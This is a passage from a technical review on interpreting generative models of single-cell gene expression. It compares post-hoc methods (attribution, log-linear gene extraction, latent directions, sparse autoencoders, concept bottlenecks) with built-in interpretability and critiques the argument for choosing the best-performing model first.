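The result also depends on the reference. If the reference is (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), the second cell's output is 1 higher than the reference output, and the whole increase is attributed to $z_1$. Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking what one wants to measure differences against. They used a blank image for handwritten digits, and for DNA either the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled sequences. For a VAE, zero is convenient because it is the centre of the prior, but there may be no real cells near it. A natural killer cell would be a better reference for studying what distinguishes B cells from natural killer cells.

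Contributions that add up to the right total can still mislead. Suppose the output is the smaller of two latent variables with values 2 and 1, so neither has an effect without the other. Gene circuits in which one gene works only while another is active have this form. In this example, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives all the credit to the smaller variable, whereas Shapley values give each variable half. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, to handle such cases better.

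An analyst can check an attribution on a decoder by changing a latent variable and decoding again, but the check has to measure the same quantity as the attribution. In the second cell, resetting $z_2$ changes nothing, although DeepLIFT gives it 0.8. Both results are correct, because resetting measures the effect of removing $z_2$ alone, while DeepLIFT measures its share of the total. An analyst who wants a single number per gene and latent variable, comparable to a loading, also has to combine many cells, which can mislead. For example, the average gradient of $z_1$ over the two cells above is 1, which is wrong for both.

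Choi, Li and Quon (2023) compared several interpretability methods, including their own siVAE, on 177,376 fetal liver cells. siVAE is a VAE with a second encoder and decoder for genes, which produce a table of loadings during training. These loadings agreed almost perfectly with DeepLIFT applied to the decoder, with a median rank correlation of 0.98. Gene Relevance, a method for interpreting any low-dimensional map of cells, hardly agreed with the attribution methods (0.11). Choi and colleagues treated the attribution methods as the gold standard because other researchers had validated them elsewhere. The comparison is therefore evidence about siVAE and Gene Relevance, and doesn't test attribution. Attributions on siVAE's encoder also strongly disagreed with those on its decoder, so the result depends on which half of the VAE the analyst examines.

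Attribution can also be slow. A backward pass through the decoder gives the gradient of one gene with respect to all latent variables, and a forward pass gives the gradient of all genes with respect to one latent variable. Computing time therefore grows with the number of genes or latent variables. Choi and colleagues needed 2.5 days to train siVAE on 1.3 million brain cells and 27,998 genes. They estimated that training an ordinary VAE and running the fastest attribution method would take about twice as long.

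An easier method is to interpret the weights of the network's last layer, which is often linear even in a deep decoder. Lopez and colleagues describe a GAN for cells in which researchers represented each gene by its last-layer weights and computed how genes vary together. Lopez and colleagues warn that this method has no theoretical guarantees and may produce spurious correlations.

### Extracting gene patterns from synthetic cells

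Treppner, Binder and Hess illustrated post-hoc interpretation with a method that Hess, Hackenberg and Binder had introduced two years earlier in *Exploring generative deep learning for omics data using log-linear models* (2020). The method needs neither gradients nor weights, and it works with any generator that can supply synthetic cells together with their latent values.

1. The analyst draws a large number of synthetic cells from the trained model, for example 10,000, and keeps the latent values belonging to each.
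2. The analyst converts every latent variable and every gene into categories, for example by calling a latent value "high" if it lies above the median.
3. For each gene, the analyst builds a cross table that counts the synthetic cells in every combination of latent state and gene state.
4. The algorithm compares these counts with those expected if the gene were independent of the latent variable, and selects the gene with the largest discrepancy.
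5. It adds that gene to the table and tests the remaining genes again, until the list reaches a length chosen in advance.

The discrepancy is $G^2 = 2\sum O \ln(O/E)$, where $O$ is the observed count in an entry of the table and $E$ is the expected count. Suppose 500 of 1,000 synthetic cells are low on a latent variable and 500 are high. Gene A is on in 100 of the low cells and 400 of the high ones, which gives a $G^2$ of about 385. Gene B is on in 240 of the low cells and 260 of the high ones, which gives about 1.6, so the algorithm picks gene A.

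From the second gene onwards, the table has more than two dimensions, and the method uses log-linear models, which write the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of effects. With gene A already on the list and gene B as the candidate, the smaller model is

$$\log m = \mu + \lambda^{U} + \lambda^{A} + \lambda^{B} + \lambda^{UA},$$

where $U$ is the latent variable. The full model adds $\lambda^{UB}$, $\lambda^{AB}$ and $\lambda^{UAB}$. Gene B's score is the improvement in $G^2$ from the smaller model to the full one, and if there are several latent variables, the highest score counts. The score includes $\lambda^{AB}$, so a gene can do well merely because it resembles one already on the list. In their simulations, Hess and colleagues noticed that genes shared by the same two neighbouring cell stages were often selected in pairs.

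The simulations are the best test of the method, because the right answer is known. Hess and colleagues simulated 1,000 cells at ten stages of development, with 32 informative genes and 18 noise genes that switch on at random. They trained a VAE and extracted seven genes at regular intervals during training. At first, most of the selected genes were noise. After about 20 passes through the data, the informative genes began to dominate, and after 75 passes nearly all the selected genes were shared by neighbouring stages. The method returned seven genes every time, so the list alone can't show whether the VAE has learned anything. Hess and colleagues strongly recommend checking the model separately, for example with its log-likelihood. In larger simulations with up to 968 noise genes, the list included as many as four noise genes even after training.

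Hess and colleagues then applied the method to 1,525 neurons from the mouse cortex and 105 marker genes, extracting 12 genes from a VAE and 12 from a deep Boltzmann machine, an older type of generative model. The two lists share eight genes, compared with one or two expected by chance. They conclude that both models learned similar structure. But non-negative matrix factorisation, a simple method without a deep network, found nine of the 12 genes from the Boltzmann machine. These genes may be easy to find in this data set, in which case the overlap is weak evidence of what either network learned.

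Hess and colleagues also compared the selected genes with 100 random sets of eight marker genes. The random sets always separated the cell types less well. This shows that the selected genes help tell cell types apart, but not that they are important to the model.

A significance test would require repeatedly shuffling each gene separately, retraining the generator and redoing the selection. Treppner and colleagues consider this feasible only for a small number of variables, so in practice the analyst chooses how many genes to list.

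### The blood-cell experiment

Treppner and colleagues trained scVI and LDVAE on their blood-cell table and used the log-linear method to extract eight genes from each.

| Model | Extracted genes |
|---|---|
| VAE (scVI) | FCN1, GZMK, IGLC3, KLRB1, MEG3, NELL2, S100A12, SH2D1B |
| LDVAE | AQP3, ARHGAP44, COTL1, FCGR3A, GPR183, IGKC, LYAR, S100A8 |

The lists have no gene in common, though some of their genes are related. S100A8 and S100A12 belong to one family, and IGKC and IGLC3 both encode parts of antibodies. Many genes mark the same cell type, and the method may pick one over another because of a tiny difference in score, so the two models could have learned the same cell types and still yield different lists. They could also have learned different things. Extracting genes from several training runs of each model would help distinguish these possibilities by showing how much the list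 varies when the model's design stays the same.

The LDVAE can also be interpreted through its loadings, so the two kinds of interpretation can be compared. From the loadings, Treppner and colleagues picked out S100A8 and S100A9 for monocytes, in addition to the two pairs of genes for B cells and natural killer cells. Of these six genes, only S100A8 is also on the log-linear list. The mismatch doesn't prove either method wrong, because a loading concerns one gene at a time, while the log-linear method is meant to find genes that form patterns together. But a biologist would follow up mostly different genes depending on the method.

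To check the lists, Treppner and colleagues gave each synthetic cell the label of a real cell with the same pattern in the eight genes, and plotted the results in two dimensions. They report that the labels were correct overall, with some deviations. These plots are also the review's evidence that a linear decoder reduces performance. This evidence is weak because Treppner and colleagues compared the plots by eye and gave no score.

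### Directions in latent space

In image generators, a concept such as a smile usually does not correspond to a single latent variable, but it may correspond to a direction that combines many of them. A simple way to find it is to encode images with and without the attribute and subtract one average from the other:

$$d = \bar z_{\text{with}} - \bar z_{\text{without}}.$$

The analyst then decodes $z + \alpha d$ for increasing values of $\alpha$ and checks whether the face starts to smile. The analyst can also find $d$ by training a classifier for the attribute on latent values and taking the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary.

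Both methods assume that straight lines in the latent space pass through realistic images, which is not true of every model. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer found that straight lines in an ordinary autoencoder's latent space produced ghost-like overlays of two pictures. To fix this, they train a second network, $T$, to translate the finished model's latent values into meaningful blocks. The user supplies pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. Training makes one block similar within each pair and the other blocks unrelated, and a leftover block holds everything the named concepts do not cover. $T$ is invertible, so the user can edit a block, translate the result back and decode it with the original decoder. The original model keeps its performance. Post-hoc concept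 bottlenecks also add a layer of named concepts to a finished generator.

Because the translation works in both directions, Esser and colleagues could test it by swapping blocks. When they combined the species block of one animal picture with the leftover block of another, the decoder produced an animal of the first species looking in the same direction as the second. In a similar test on a classifier of coloured digits, random changes to the colour block hardly affected the predicted digit, but changes to the digit block did affect it, as expected of a classifier that has learned to ignore colour.

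Swapping and editing can also reveal that a label is incomplete. Esser and colleagues computed a direction for beards from photographs of celebrities and applied it to four faces. All four grew beards, but three also changed gender, because the two attributes are strongly correlated in the photographs. The direction describes a pattern that the model learned, but "beard" is only part of that pattern. The extra change is easy to see in a face, but a second process hidden in a direction for gene expression would be much harder to notice. Invertibility doesn't help here, since it guarantees only that the translation loses no information. The user chooses the concepts, and the original network may not treat them as separate units.

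The same arithmetic works on cells. Treppner and colleagues describe a method that takes the average latent difference between treated and untreated cells of one type and adds it to untreated cells of another type, to predict how these would respond to the drug. *Latent space arithmetic on data embeddings from healthy multi-tissue human RNA-seq decodes disease modules* uses a VAE trained only on healthy tissue to find gene modules linked to disease. Across 25 disease data sets, these modules predicted known disease genes better than a standard comparison of expression levels did. Tests like these are valuable because they compare the explanation with biology, but they assess the model and the explanation together, so a failed prediction could be due to either.

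### Sparse autoencoders

A language model has no short list of latent variables to examine. Each of its layers represents a piece of text as a vector of activations, often thousands of numbers long, and a single number may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few directions that are, ideally, easier to interpret. The analyst runs the finished model on a large amount of text, saves the activation vectors $h$ from one layer, and trains a small second network to reconstruct them:

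$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $a$, called features, usually far outnumber the entries of $h$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j,$$

so the network has to reconstruct the activations well while keeping most features at zero for any given input. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the activations. These columns have a fixed length, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the columns.

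Suppose the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network can reconstruct the vector exactly from the first two directions, with a penalty of $2.8\lambda$, or from the third alone, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. Because both reconstructions are exact, only the sparsity penalty favors the third direction. The reconstruction gives no evidence about which directions the language model itself uses, and its next layer might well use the two numbers separately. The sparse VAE from the previous section also favors few connections, but that preference shapes the generator itself.

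To name a feature, the analyst reads the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. The analyst can do the same with image generators. In a diffusion model, the activation vectors come from different positions in the image and denoising steps, and the analyst looks at the image regions where a feature is active.

A basic check on descriptive accuracy is to replace $h$ with $\hat h$ while the language model is running and measure how much worse it predicts the next piece of text. If its predictions get much worse, the features have missed something the model uses. To check a single feature, the analyst changes its value and lets the model continue from the altered activations. Removing a feature labelled "French" should make French text less likely and leave English text mostly unaffected. Amplifying it is a less reliable test, because a large enough change pushes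 the activations outside their normal range, and the resulting output may have little to do with how the model usually works. The label needs its own test on new texts, including ones that activate the feature only weakly, since the strongest examples can suggest a narrower meaning than the feature has.

These tests are necessary because a sparse autoencoder is itself a trained model, with errors and biases, and can find plausible-looking features even in the activations of an untrained network.

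### Explaining a generator through examples

*PXGen* (Huang, Weng and Yang, 2025) explains a generator by sorting examples, called anchors, according to how the model handles them. The user chooses the anchors, which need not come from the training data. In the main demonstration, the model is a VAE trained on 4,000 handwritten zeros, and the anchors are about 54,000 images of other digits plus about 2,000 zeros.

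PXGen computes two numbers for each anchor. One is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for the anchor and the prior, which is low if the model gives the image an ordinary place in the latent space. The other is the squared error between the anchor and its reconstruction. To decide what counts as low, Huang and colleagues generate images from the model, compute the same two numbers for them, and use the maximum of each, averaged over several rounds. This sorts the anchors into four groups:

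| | Low reconstruction error | High reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Low KL divergence | Typical of the model | Placed among the zeros but reconstructed badly |
| High KL divergence | Unusual place but reconstructed well | Foreign to the model |

The top right group, which Huang and colleagues call "model delusion", includes other digits that the decoder turns into something like a zero. The bottom left group, "aligned conception", includes many ones, which the VAE reconstructs well although its training data contained no ones. Because a group can contain thousands of images, PXGen picks a few to show the user, either to be as different from each other as possible or to represent clusters.

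The two numbers are essentially the two terms of the VAE's training objective, calculated for one image at a time. PXGen therefore shows which examples the model fits well and in which respect it fails on the others, but it does not explain what any latent variable means. For a cell generator, an analyst could use cells from another laboratory as anchors and look for those that the model places at an ordinary latent position but reconstructs poorly. Huang and colleagues describe the model as a black box, although calculating both numbers requires access to its encoder.

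Huang and colleagues tested PXGen by sorting the 5,923 training images of another VAE for zeros into groups, training new models on subsets, and comparing the generated images with those of the original. A model trained only on the "typical" group stayed closer to the original than one trained after removing the same number of images at random. It also stayed closer than a model trained on images selected by VAE-TracIn, which estimates each training image's influence by following the training process and took at least a hundred times longer. This supports the claim that PXGen finds representative training images. The test doesn't cover the "delusion" and "aligned conception" groups, whose names are Huang and colleagues' interpretation of the two numbers.

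## The argument for choosing the best-performing model first

The flexibility argument of Treppner and colleagues, that an analyst can pick the best-performing model first and interpret it afterwards, has four premises:

1. Analysts can rank models by performance without regard to how they will interpret them.
2. Building interpretability into a model lowers its performance.
3. A post-hoc method exists for whichever model performs best.
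4. The method's explanation describes that model faithfully enough to be useful.

A model may score well even when it is unclear what its latent variables mean. This is a problem for ranking models by score, and the next section discusses it. Existing experiments give more direct evidence about how much constraints reduce performance, which models post-hoc methods can handle, and how faithful the explanations are.

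### Where the argument comes from

Treppner and colleagues credit the idea to Samek and colleagues, and their wording closely follows *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2020 review by Samek, Montavon and colleagues. Its introduction describes the review's focus as post-hoc methods, which "take any model, typically the best performing one" and analyse it in a second step. An earlier tutorial, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), defines post-hoc interpretability as starting from a given trained model, so the definition does not include choosing the best model first.

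The review's standard example is simpler than a generative model. It is a function that takes a list of measurements and returns one score, such as the evidence for a disease. The analyst ranks such models by how accurate the score is and then explains that score. Analysts rank generative models by likelihood or sample quality but usually want to explain the latent variables, which neither measure assesses directly.

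Other versions of the argument make the choice depend on how much built-in interpretability reduces performance in the case at hand. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests a post-hoc method when training a network to explain itself makes it significantly worse at its task. It also mentions a self-explaining model, trained on the explanations as well as the task, that did better than a network trained only on the task. Murdoch and colleagues' rule of preferring a built-in method that performs reasonably well leads to similar advice.

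It also depends on how much the explanation gets wrong. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, distinguishes the true relationship in nature, $f$, from the function a model learns, $h$, and the explanation, $p$. For any distance $d$ that obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(f, p) \le d(f, h) + d(h, p).$$

If a model is fully readable, $p$ equals $h$ and the last term is zero. Suppose, in made-up units, that the best model is 1.0 away from the truth and a readable one is 1.3 away. Explaining the best model post hoc then has the better guarantee only if the explanation is less than 0.3 away from that model. This is a worst-case bound, and the two errors can partly cancel. For example, an explanation that omits something the model learned from noise is less faithful to the model but closer to the truth.

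### What a constraint costs

A neural network can represent any linear decoder, so the best unrestricted model fits the training data at least as well as the best linear one. That guarantee does not extend to new data. Moran and colleagues' sparse VAE predicted held-out data better than an ordinary VAE, and expiMap aligned data sets better than scVI. LDVAE, however, reconstructs cells less well than scVI, and Lopez and colleagues write that it trades model fit for interpretability.

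Choi and colleagues tried to avoid this trade with siVAE, which produces loadings without requiring a linear decoder. In an ordinary VAE, the decoder passes a cell's latent values through several hidden layers and then computes each gene's expected value as a weighted sum of the last layer. The weights for each gene are free parameters. In siVAE, a second network computes them. Each gene has its own latent values, which one encoder infers from that gene's measurements across all training cells, just as another encoder infers a cell's latent values from its measurements across all genes. The model for gene $g$ in cell $c$ is

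$$z_c,\, v_g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad x_{cg} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(a(v_g)^\top b(z_c),\ \sigma_c^2\big).$$

Here $z_c$ holds the cell's latent values, $v_g$ holds the gene's, $a$ and $b$ are the two decoders, and $\sigma_c^2$ is a noise variance predicted for each cell. The measurements are centred and scaled.

So far, nothing connects the first entry of $v_g$ with the first entry of $z_c$, so $v_g$ is not yet a list of loadings. Choi and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective:

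$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{c,g} \log \mathcal{N}\big(x_{cg};\ v_g^\top z_c,\ 1\big)\Big].$$

The term is larger when the product $v_g^\top z_c$, the formula of probabilistic PCA, predicts the measurement well. For example, a gene with loadings (1.5, 0) in a cell at (2, 1) has a product of 3. If the measured value is 2, the term lowers the objective by 0.025 at the default weight of $\gamma = 0.05$. The same error in the main reconstruction term would lower it by 0.5 if the noise variance were 1. The decoders can therefore predict the measured value of 2 even though the product is 3. This freedom preserves the non-linearity, but siVAE's loadings then only approximate what its decoder does, whereas LDVAE's matrix fixes the decoder's output up to the rescaling and the softmax.

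The main test used 177,376 fetal liver cells of 40 types. In each of five rounds, Choi and colleagues trained the models on four fifths of the cells, encoded the rest, and predicted each remaining cell's type from its 80 nearest neighbours in the latent space. siVAE was about as accurate as an ordinary VAE, and LDVAE and scETM were significantly less accurate. Removing the penalty by setting $\gamma$ to zero made siVAE slightly more accurate. As Choi and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 100, siVAE's accuracy moved smoothly towards that of a version with linear decoders.

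Linearity explains only part of LDVAE's lower accuracy. LDVAE also models raw counts with a negative binomial distribution, while the ordinary VAE in this test used a normal distribution. When Choi and colleagues used a negative binomial distribution in siVAE, its accuracy fell too. The linear version of siVAE was more accurate than LDVAE but less accurate than the full model, which is better evidence that linearity itself reduces accuracy.

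All the models in this test had only two latent variables, which is convenient for plotting but far below scVI's default of ten. This probably put the linear decoder at a particular disadvantage, because it has to fit 40 cell types onto a flat plane, whereas a non-linear decoder can bend the plane through the data. Choi and colleagues used 64 latent variables for their analyses of gene networks. In one, they took 152 well-connected genes, found each gene's 20 nearest neighbours according to each method, and measured how well the neighbours predicted the gene. LDVAE's neighbours explained 77.2% of the variance, against a median of 79.9% for most of the other methods. That gap is less than three percentage points, though it can't be compared directly with the earlier result because the tasks differ.

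The accuracy test measures how well the latent space separates known cell types, not likelihood or reconstruction quality. Choi and colleagues designed both siVAE and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

One siVAE simulation used 5,000 cells with five groups of 50 genes that vary together and 50 genes that vary independently. siVAE placed the independent genes close to zero on both latent variables, so an analyst could recognise them as unrelated to the rest. Without the penalty that makes the model interpretable, these genes still clustered, but not necessarily near zero. In this simulation, the penalty therefore also made noisy genes easier to spot. But independent noise is easier to recognise than a batch effect, which changes many genes together, much like one of the five simulated groups. siVAE would presumably give those genes large loadings.

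### Concepts trained into a language model

Requiring a model to be interpretable could reduce its performance more as models get larger, though researchers at Guide Labs dispute this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that learns by filling in masked pieces of text. The researchers inserted a module trained to represent named concepts between the main network and the output layer. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they extracted more than 33,000 from millions of documents and trained a separate annotator, which labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

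A language model usually scores each candidate token $y$ by multiplying an internal vector $h$ by a vector of weights $W_y$. In outline, the concept module makes $h$ a sum of contributions $h_k$ from the named concepts and a remainder $r$, which makes the score a sum as well:

$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y = \sum_k h_k^\top W_y + r^\top W_y.$$

An analyst can see exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score. As in LDVAE, this exactness applies only to the last step. The main network, which determines how active each concept is, is still a large transformer that nobody can interpret directly, and the remainder doesn't correspond to any named concept.

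To measure how much the concept module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model with and without it, using compute budgets that differed by up to about a thousandfold. They report that the module shifts the exponents of the scaling laws by a small, fixed amount for each type, and they conclude that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with scale. They also report that larger models predict concepts more accurately and route more of each prediction through those concepts.

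However, a fixed shift in an exponent produces a gap that widens as compute grows. If one quantity grows as $C^{0.50}$ and another as $C^{0.51}$, where $C$ is compute, their ratio increases by about 7% over a thousandfold increase in $C$. The exponents here describe how the best model size and amount of training data grow with compute. To find how much the module reduces performance, an analyst has to compare the losses of models with and without it at each compute budget.

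Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. It came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times more compute. This makes it plausible that a readable model can be competitive, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of using less compute. The smaller models trained with and without the module are a better test of the constraint. All of these figures come from the developers, and their estimate that the module would shrink from 4% of the parameters to below 1% in the largest models is an extrapolation.

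### Adding concepts before or after training

Researchers have added concept bottlenecks to image generators both during and after training. A concept bottleneck is a layer that the model's information has to pass through, and its units stand for named concepts, such as "smiling". Because a list of concepts never covers everything in a picture, generators also need a channel for information that isn't tied to a named concept. The built-in version, the concept bottleneck generative model (CBGM), requires training the whole generator from scratch on images with concept labels.

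In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) insert a concept bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE) into an already trained generator. The CB-AE converts an intermediate layer's activations into concept scores and 40 unnamed numbers, then converts these back into activations for the remaining layers. The generator's weights stay frozen. Training aims to keep the picture the same as it would be without the CB-AE, match the concept scores to the labels from an existing classifier, and ensure that changing a concept score changes the picture so that the classifier detects the new concept.

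Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a simpler concept controller. It predicts concepts from the same activations but is not part of the path that generates the picture. To change a concept, the user searches for a small change in the activations that alters the controller's prediction. The table compares the three methods on photographs of celebrities, using StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN. Image error is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

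| | CBGM (built in) | CB-AE (added later) | Controller (added later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image error of the original generator | 9.0 | 7.66 | 7.66 |
| Image error with the concept layer | 9.1 | 9.52 | – |
| Training time in GPU hours | 50 | 14 | 6 |

The bottleneck added afterwards reduced image quality more than the built-in one, CBGM, did. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that CBGM did better because its training includes the generator's own objective. The loss of quality counts against the flexibility argument, which assumes that interpreting the chosen model doesn't reduce its performance. That assumption holds for a method that only observes the model, such as the controller, and the image error was 7.65 even after users' changes. But the images don't depend on the controller's concepts, so its predictions can be accurate without showing how the generator works.

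The comparison between CB-AE and CBGM is not fully matched. CBGM's image-quality figures come from its original publication, the two generators differed in quality to begin with, and Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce CBGM's results with the released code. CB-AE's advantage in control is also uneven. On small pictures of celebrities, CB-AE succeeded in 47% of attempts to change a concept, compared with a reported 26% for CBGM. On pictures of birds, both succeeded about 21% of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that these rates do not measure whether an attempt to add a smile, for example, also changed the hair colour.

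The main claim for the post-hoc methods is that they train 4 to 15 times faster than CBGM. Averaged over nine combinations of generator and data set, the CB-AE trains about 4 times faster and the controller nearly 16 times faster. But the post-hoc times don't include training the original generator. For StyleGAN2, the 50 hours listed for CBGM are the training time of the base model, so someone without a finished generator would need about 64 hours in total for the post-hoc route. People working with images can often download a generator, but a biologist with a new table of cell data usually has to train one.

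The named concepts also depend on the classifier that supplies the labels. When Kulkarni and colleagues replaced it with a general-purpose model that needs only the concepts' names, the accuracy of CB-AE's concept scores fell from 86% to 67%, and the success rate for changing concepts fell from 40% to 21%.

*Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models* (Adel, Ghahramani and Weller, 2018) compares built-in and post-hoc methods that use the same kind of labels. The post-hoc method, the interpretable lens, passes the latent values $z$ of a trained VAE through a chain of invertible transformations to get new values $z^*$. The user labels a few examples with attributes, such as the identity and stroke thickness of handwritten digits, and training makes these attributes depend linearly on $z^*$. Because the transformations are invertible, as in Esser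 and colleagues' network, the user can recover $z$ and reconstruct the data as well as before.

The built-in method trains the VAE and the link to the attributes together. It adds the following quantity to the usual objective, where $s$ stands for the attributes, $x$ for the data and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(z^*, s) - \beta\, I(z^*, x).$$

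The model should therefore keep information about the attributes and discard other details of the data. To score both methods, Adel and colleagues took the latent variable most informative about each attribute and measured how well it linearly predicted that attribute on test data.

| Data | Lens added to a finished VAE | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| House numbers in street photographs | 85.7% | 90.1% |
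| Pictures of chairs | 87.4% | 89.8% |

The lens did better on handwritten digits, and joint training did better on the other two data sets. Adel and colleagues explain that the lens works well when the finished model's latent space represents the data well, while joint training has an advantage when the data contain few variations of each object. The lens can use only what the VAE kept. Since $z$ is computed from $x$, and $z^*$ from $z$,

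$$I(z^*, s) \le I(z, s) \le I(x, s).$$

No post-hoc method that works from the latent values can recover information missing from them. For instance, if a VAE does not encode a rare cell type because doing so would barely improve the likelihood, no later analysis of its latent space can recover that cell type. An analyst who ranks models by likelihood alone may therefore choose one that has discarded the information the biologist wanted, even if another model with a slightly lower score kept it.

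### Which models a post-hoc method can handle

Only some post-hoc methods can be applied to any kind of model, although Treppner and colleagues write this of post-hoc methods in general. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) separates techniques that work on any model from those designed for particular types. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, which traces an output back through the layers, works only on neural networks.

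For generators, the main restriction is access to latent values. The log-linear method works on any generator that provides latent values along with its samples, but PXGen also needs an encoder. A GAN normally has no encoder, so an analyst can't easily find where a real cell lies in its latent space. Diffusion models pose a different problem. Their early steps produce almost pure noise, so Kulkarni and colleagues apply the CB-AE only to noise levels below 400 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The original model handles the noisier steps without any readable concepts.

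Computing time can also rule out a method. Choi and colleagues timed the methods on a data set with up to 240,000 regions of DNA per cell, in addition to the 1.3 million brain cells. With 20 latent variables, DeepLIFT took 2.9 days per 10,000 regions, or about 70 days for all 240,000. siVAE took about four minutes per 10,000 regions. Gradients computed one latent variable at a time took less than a minute per 10,000 regions, but about four hours for each additional latent variable. Choi and colleagues did not include Shapley values or integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference point) in these scaling tests because they were too slow.

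An analyst rarely needs to explain every cell, so these times are less of an obstacle. Explaining a random 10,000 of the 1.3 million brain cells would cut the attribution time by a factor of 130. The sample might miss rare cell types, but the analyst can include more cells from small clusters. Post-hoc methods are therefore feasible for most models of gene expression, although the analyst may have to choose a fast method over the one best suited to the question.

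### Whether the explanation is faithful enough

Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between siVAE's loadings and DeepLIFT, but this is limited evidence that post-hoc explanations are faithful. They applied DeepLIFT to siVAE's own decoder, which the penalty pulls towards a linear relationship, and different methods should agree more easily on such a model than on an unrestricted VAE. siVAE's median correlation with all three attribution methods used as the standard for judging it was only 0.73, so at least one of them ranked genes noticeably differently from DeepLIFT.

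The mismatch between attributions on siVAE's encoder and decoder also matters because earlier work suggested using the encoder to save time. Choi and colleagues recommend the decoder, since it maps latent values to genes, while the encoder only estimates where each cell lies in the latent space. An analyst who used the encoder could report the wrong genes for a latent variable even if the model had learned the right ones.

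Deeper networks can make the problem worse. Samek and colleagues describe the "shattered gradient" effect, in which a deep network's gradient changes much faster than its output and looks like random noise. In their example, an image classifier's score for "barbell" changes gradually across consecutive video frames of a weightlifter, but the gradient jumps around. In the worst case, the number of jumps grows exponentially with depth. Averaging the gradient over many slightly altered inputs reduces the effect. Still, the depth that helps a network perform best in the comparison can also make it harder to explain, so the two error terms in the triangle inequality are not independent.

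Rudin made a more general objection in 2019, arguing, in Oh's summary, that post-hoc methods can't provide genuine scientific understanding because they only approximate a model's behaviour and give no direct access to how it works. An explanation that reproduced a complex model exactly would be as hard to understand as the model, and a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Oh also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when used to infer a model's behaviour.

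Oh replies that scientists often learn from simplifications that are not strictly true, so a post-hoc explanation can be useful if researchers say where it is likely to fail and test what it suggests about the world. Oh adds that a model with built-in interpretability is also a simplification, though it simplifies nature rather than another model, so critics who accept one kind of approximation should not reject the other on principle.

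The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of human pancreas tissue. The best model relied more on nerve structures and two less-studied cell types than on the insulin-producing beta cells that researchers usually focus on. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that it was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes. Their analysis adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, patient group and staining method. Adjusting for staining is especially useful because staining differences are technical noise that an image model could easily learn.

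Once researchers have measured the distances directly, it hardly matters whether the explanation described the model faithfully, because the explanation only supplied hypotheses and the measurements provide the evidence. Oh's defence is convincing for this use, though every false lead uses up laboratory time. Rudin's objection is stronger when the explanation itself is the result, for instance when a paper presents the genes extracted from a latent variable as a biological program without testing them further. Oh's comparison with models that have built-in interpretability also omits the errors that a post-hoc explanation adds to the model's own.

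Oh explicitly excludes generative models, relies on a single case study, and gives no measurable criterion for when an approximation is good enough. The defence also assumes that the model approximates the natural phenomenon well. If a gene expression generator reproduces a batch effect as if it were biological variation, this assumption is false before anyone tries to explain the model.

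## Why a good fit does not fix the meaning of the latent variables

The first premise of the flexibility argument is that analysts can rank models by performance before deciding how to interpret them. This premise fails if two models can have the same score but latent variables with different meanings, which happens even in probabilistic PCA.

### Rotated loadings

Take a model with two genes, A and B, and two latent variables. The second matrix of loadings below is the first one rotated by 45 degrees:

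$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = WR = \begin{pmatrix} 2.12 & -2.12 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An analyst using $W$ would report one latent variable for gene A and another for gene B. The same analyst using $W'$ would report a program that raises both genes and a switch that lowers A while raising B. Yet multiplying either matrix by its transpose gives variances of 9 and 1 and a covariance of 0. The covariance is 0 for $W'$ because the contributions of the program and the switch cancel out (2.12 × 0.71 − 2.12 × 0.71 = 0). The two models give every possible data set the same likelihood, so the analyst cannot use held-out cells or a larger sample to choose between them.

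The same argument works for a neural network. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, so does $Rz$ for any rotation $R$, so a decoder $f'(z) = f(Rz)$ generates the same distribution of cells as $f$. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) proved that such a rotation leaves the likelihood unchanged, and the ELBO too if the encoder's distribution rotates with the decoder. Their example is a face model with latent variables for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the model reconstructs faces as well as before, but each latent variable mixes all three attributes.

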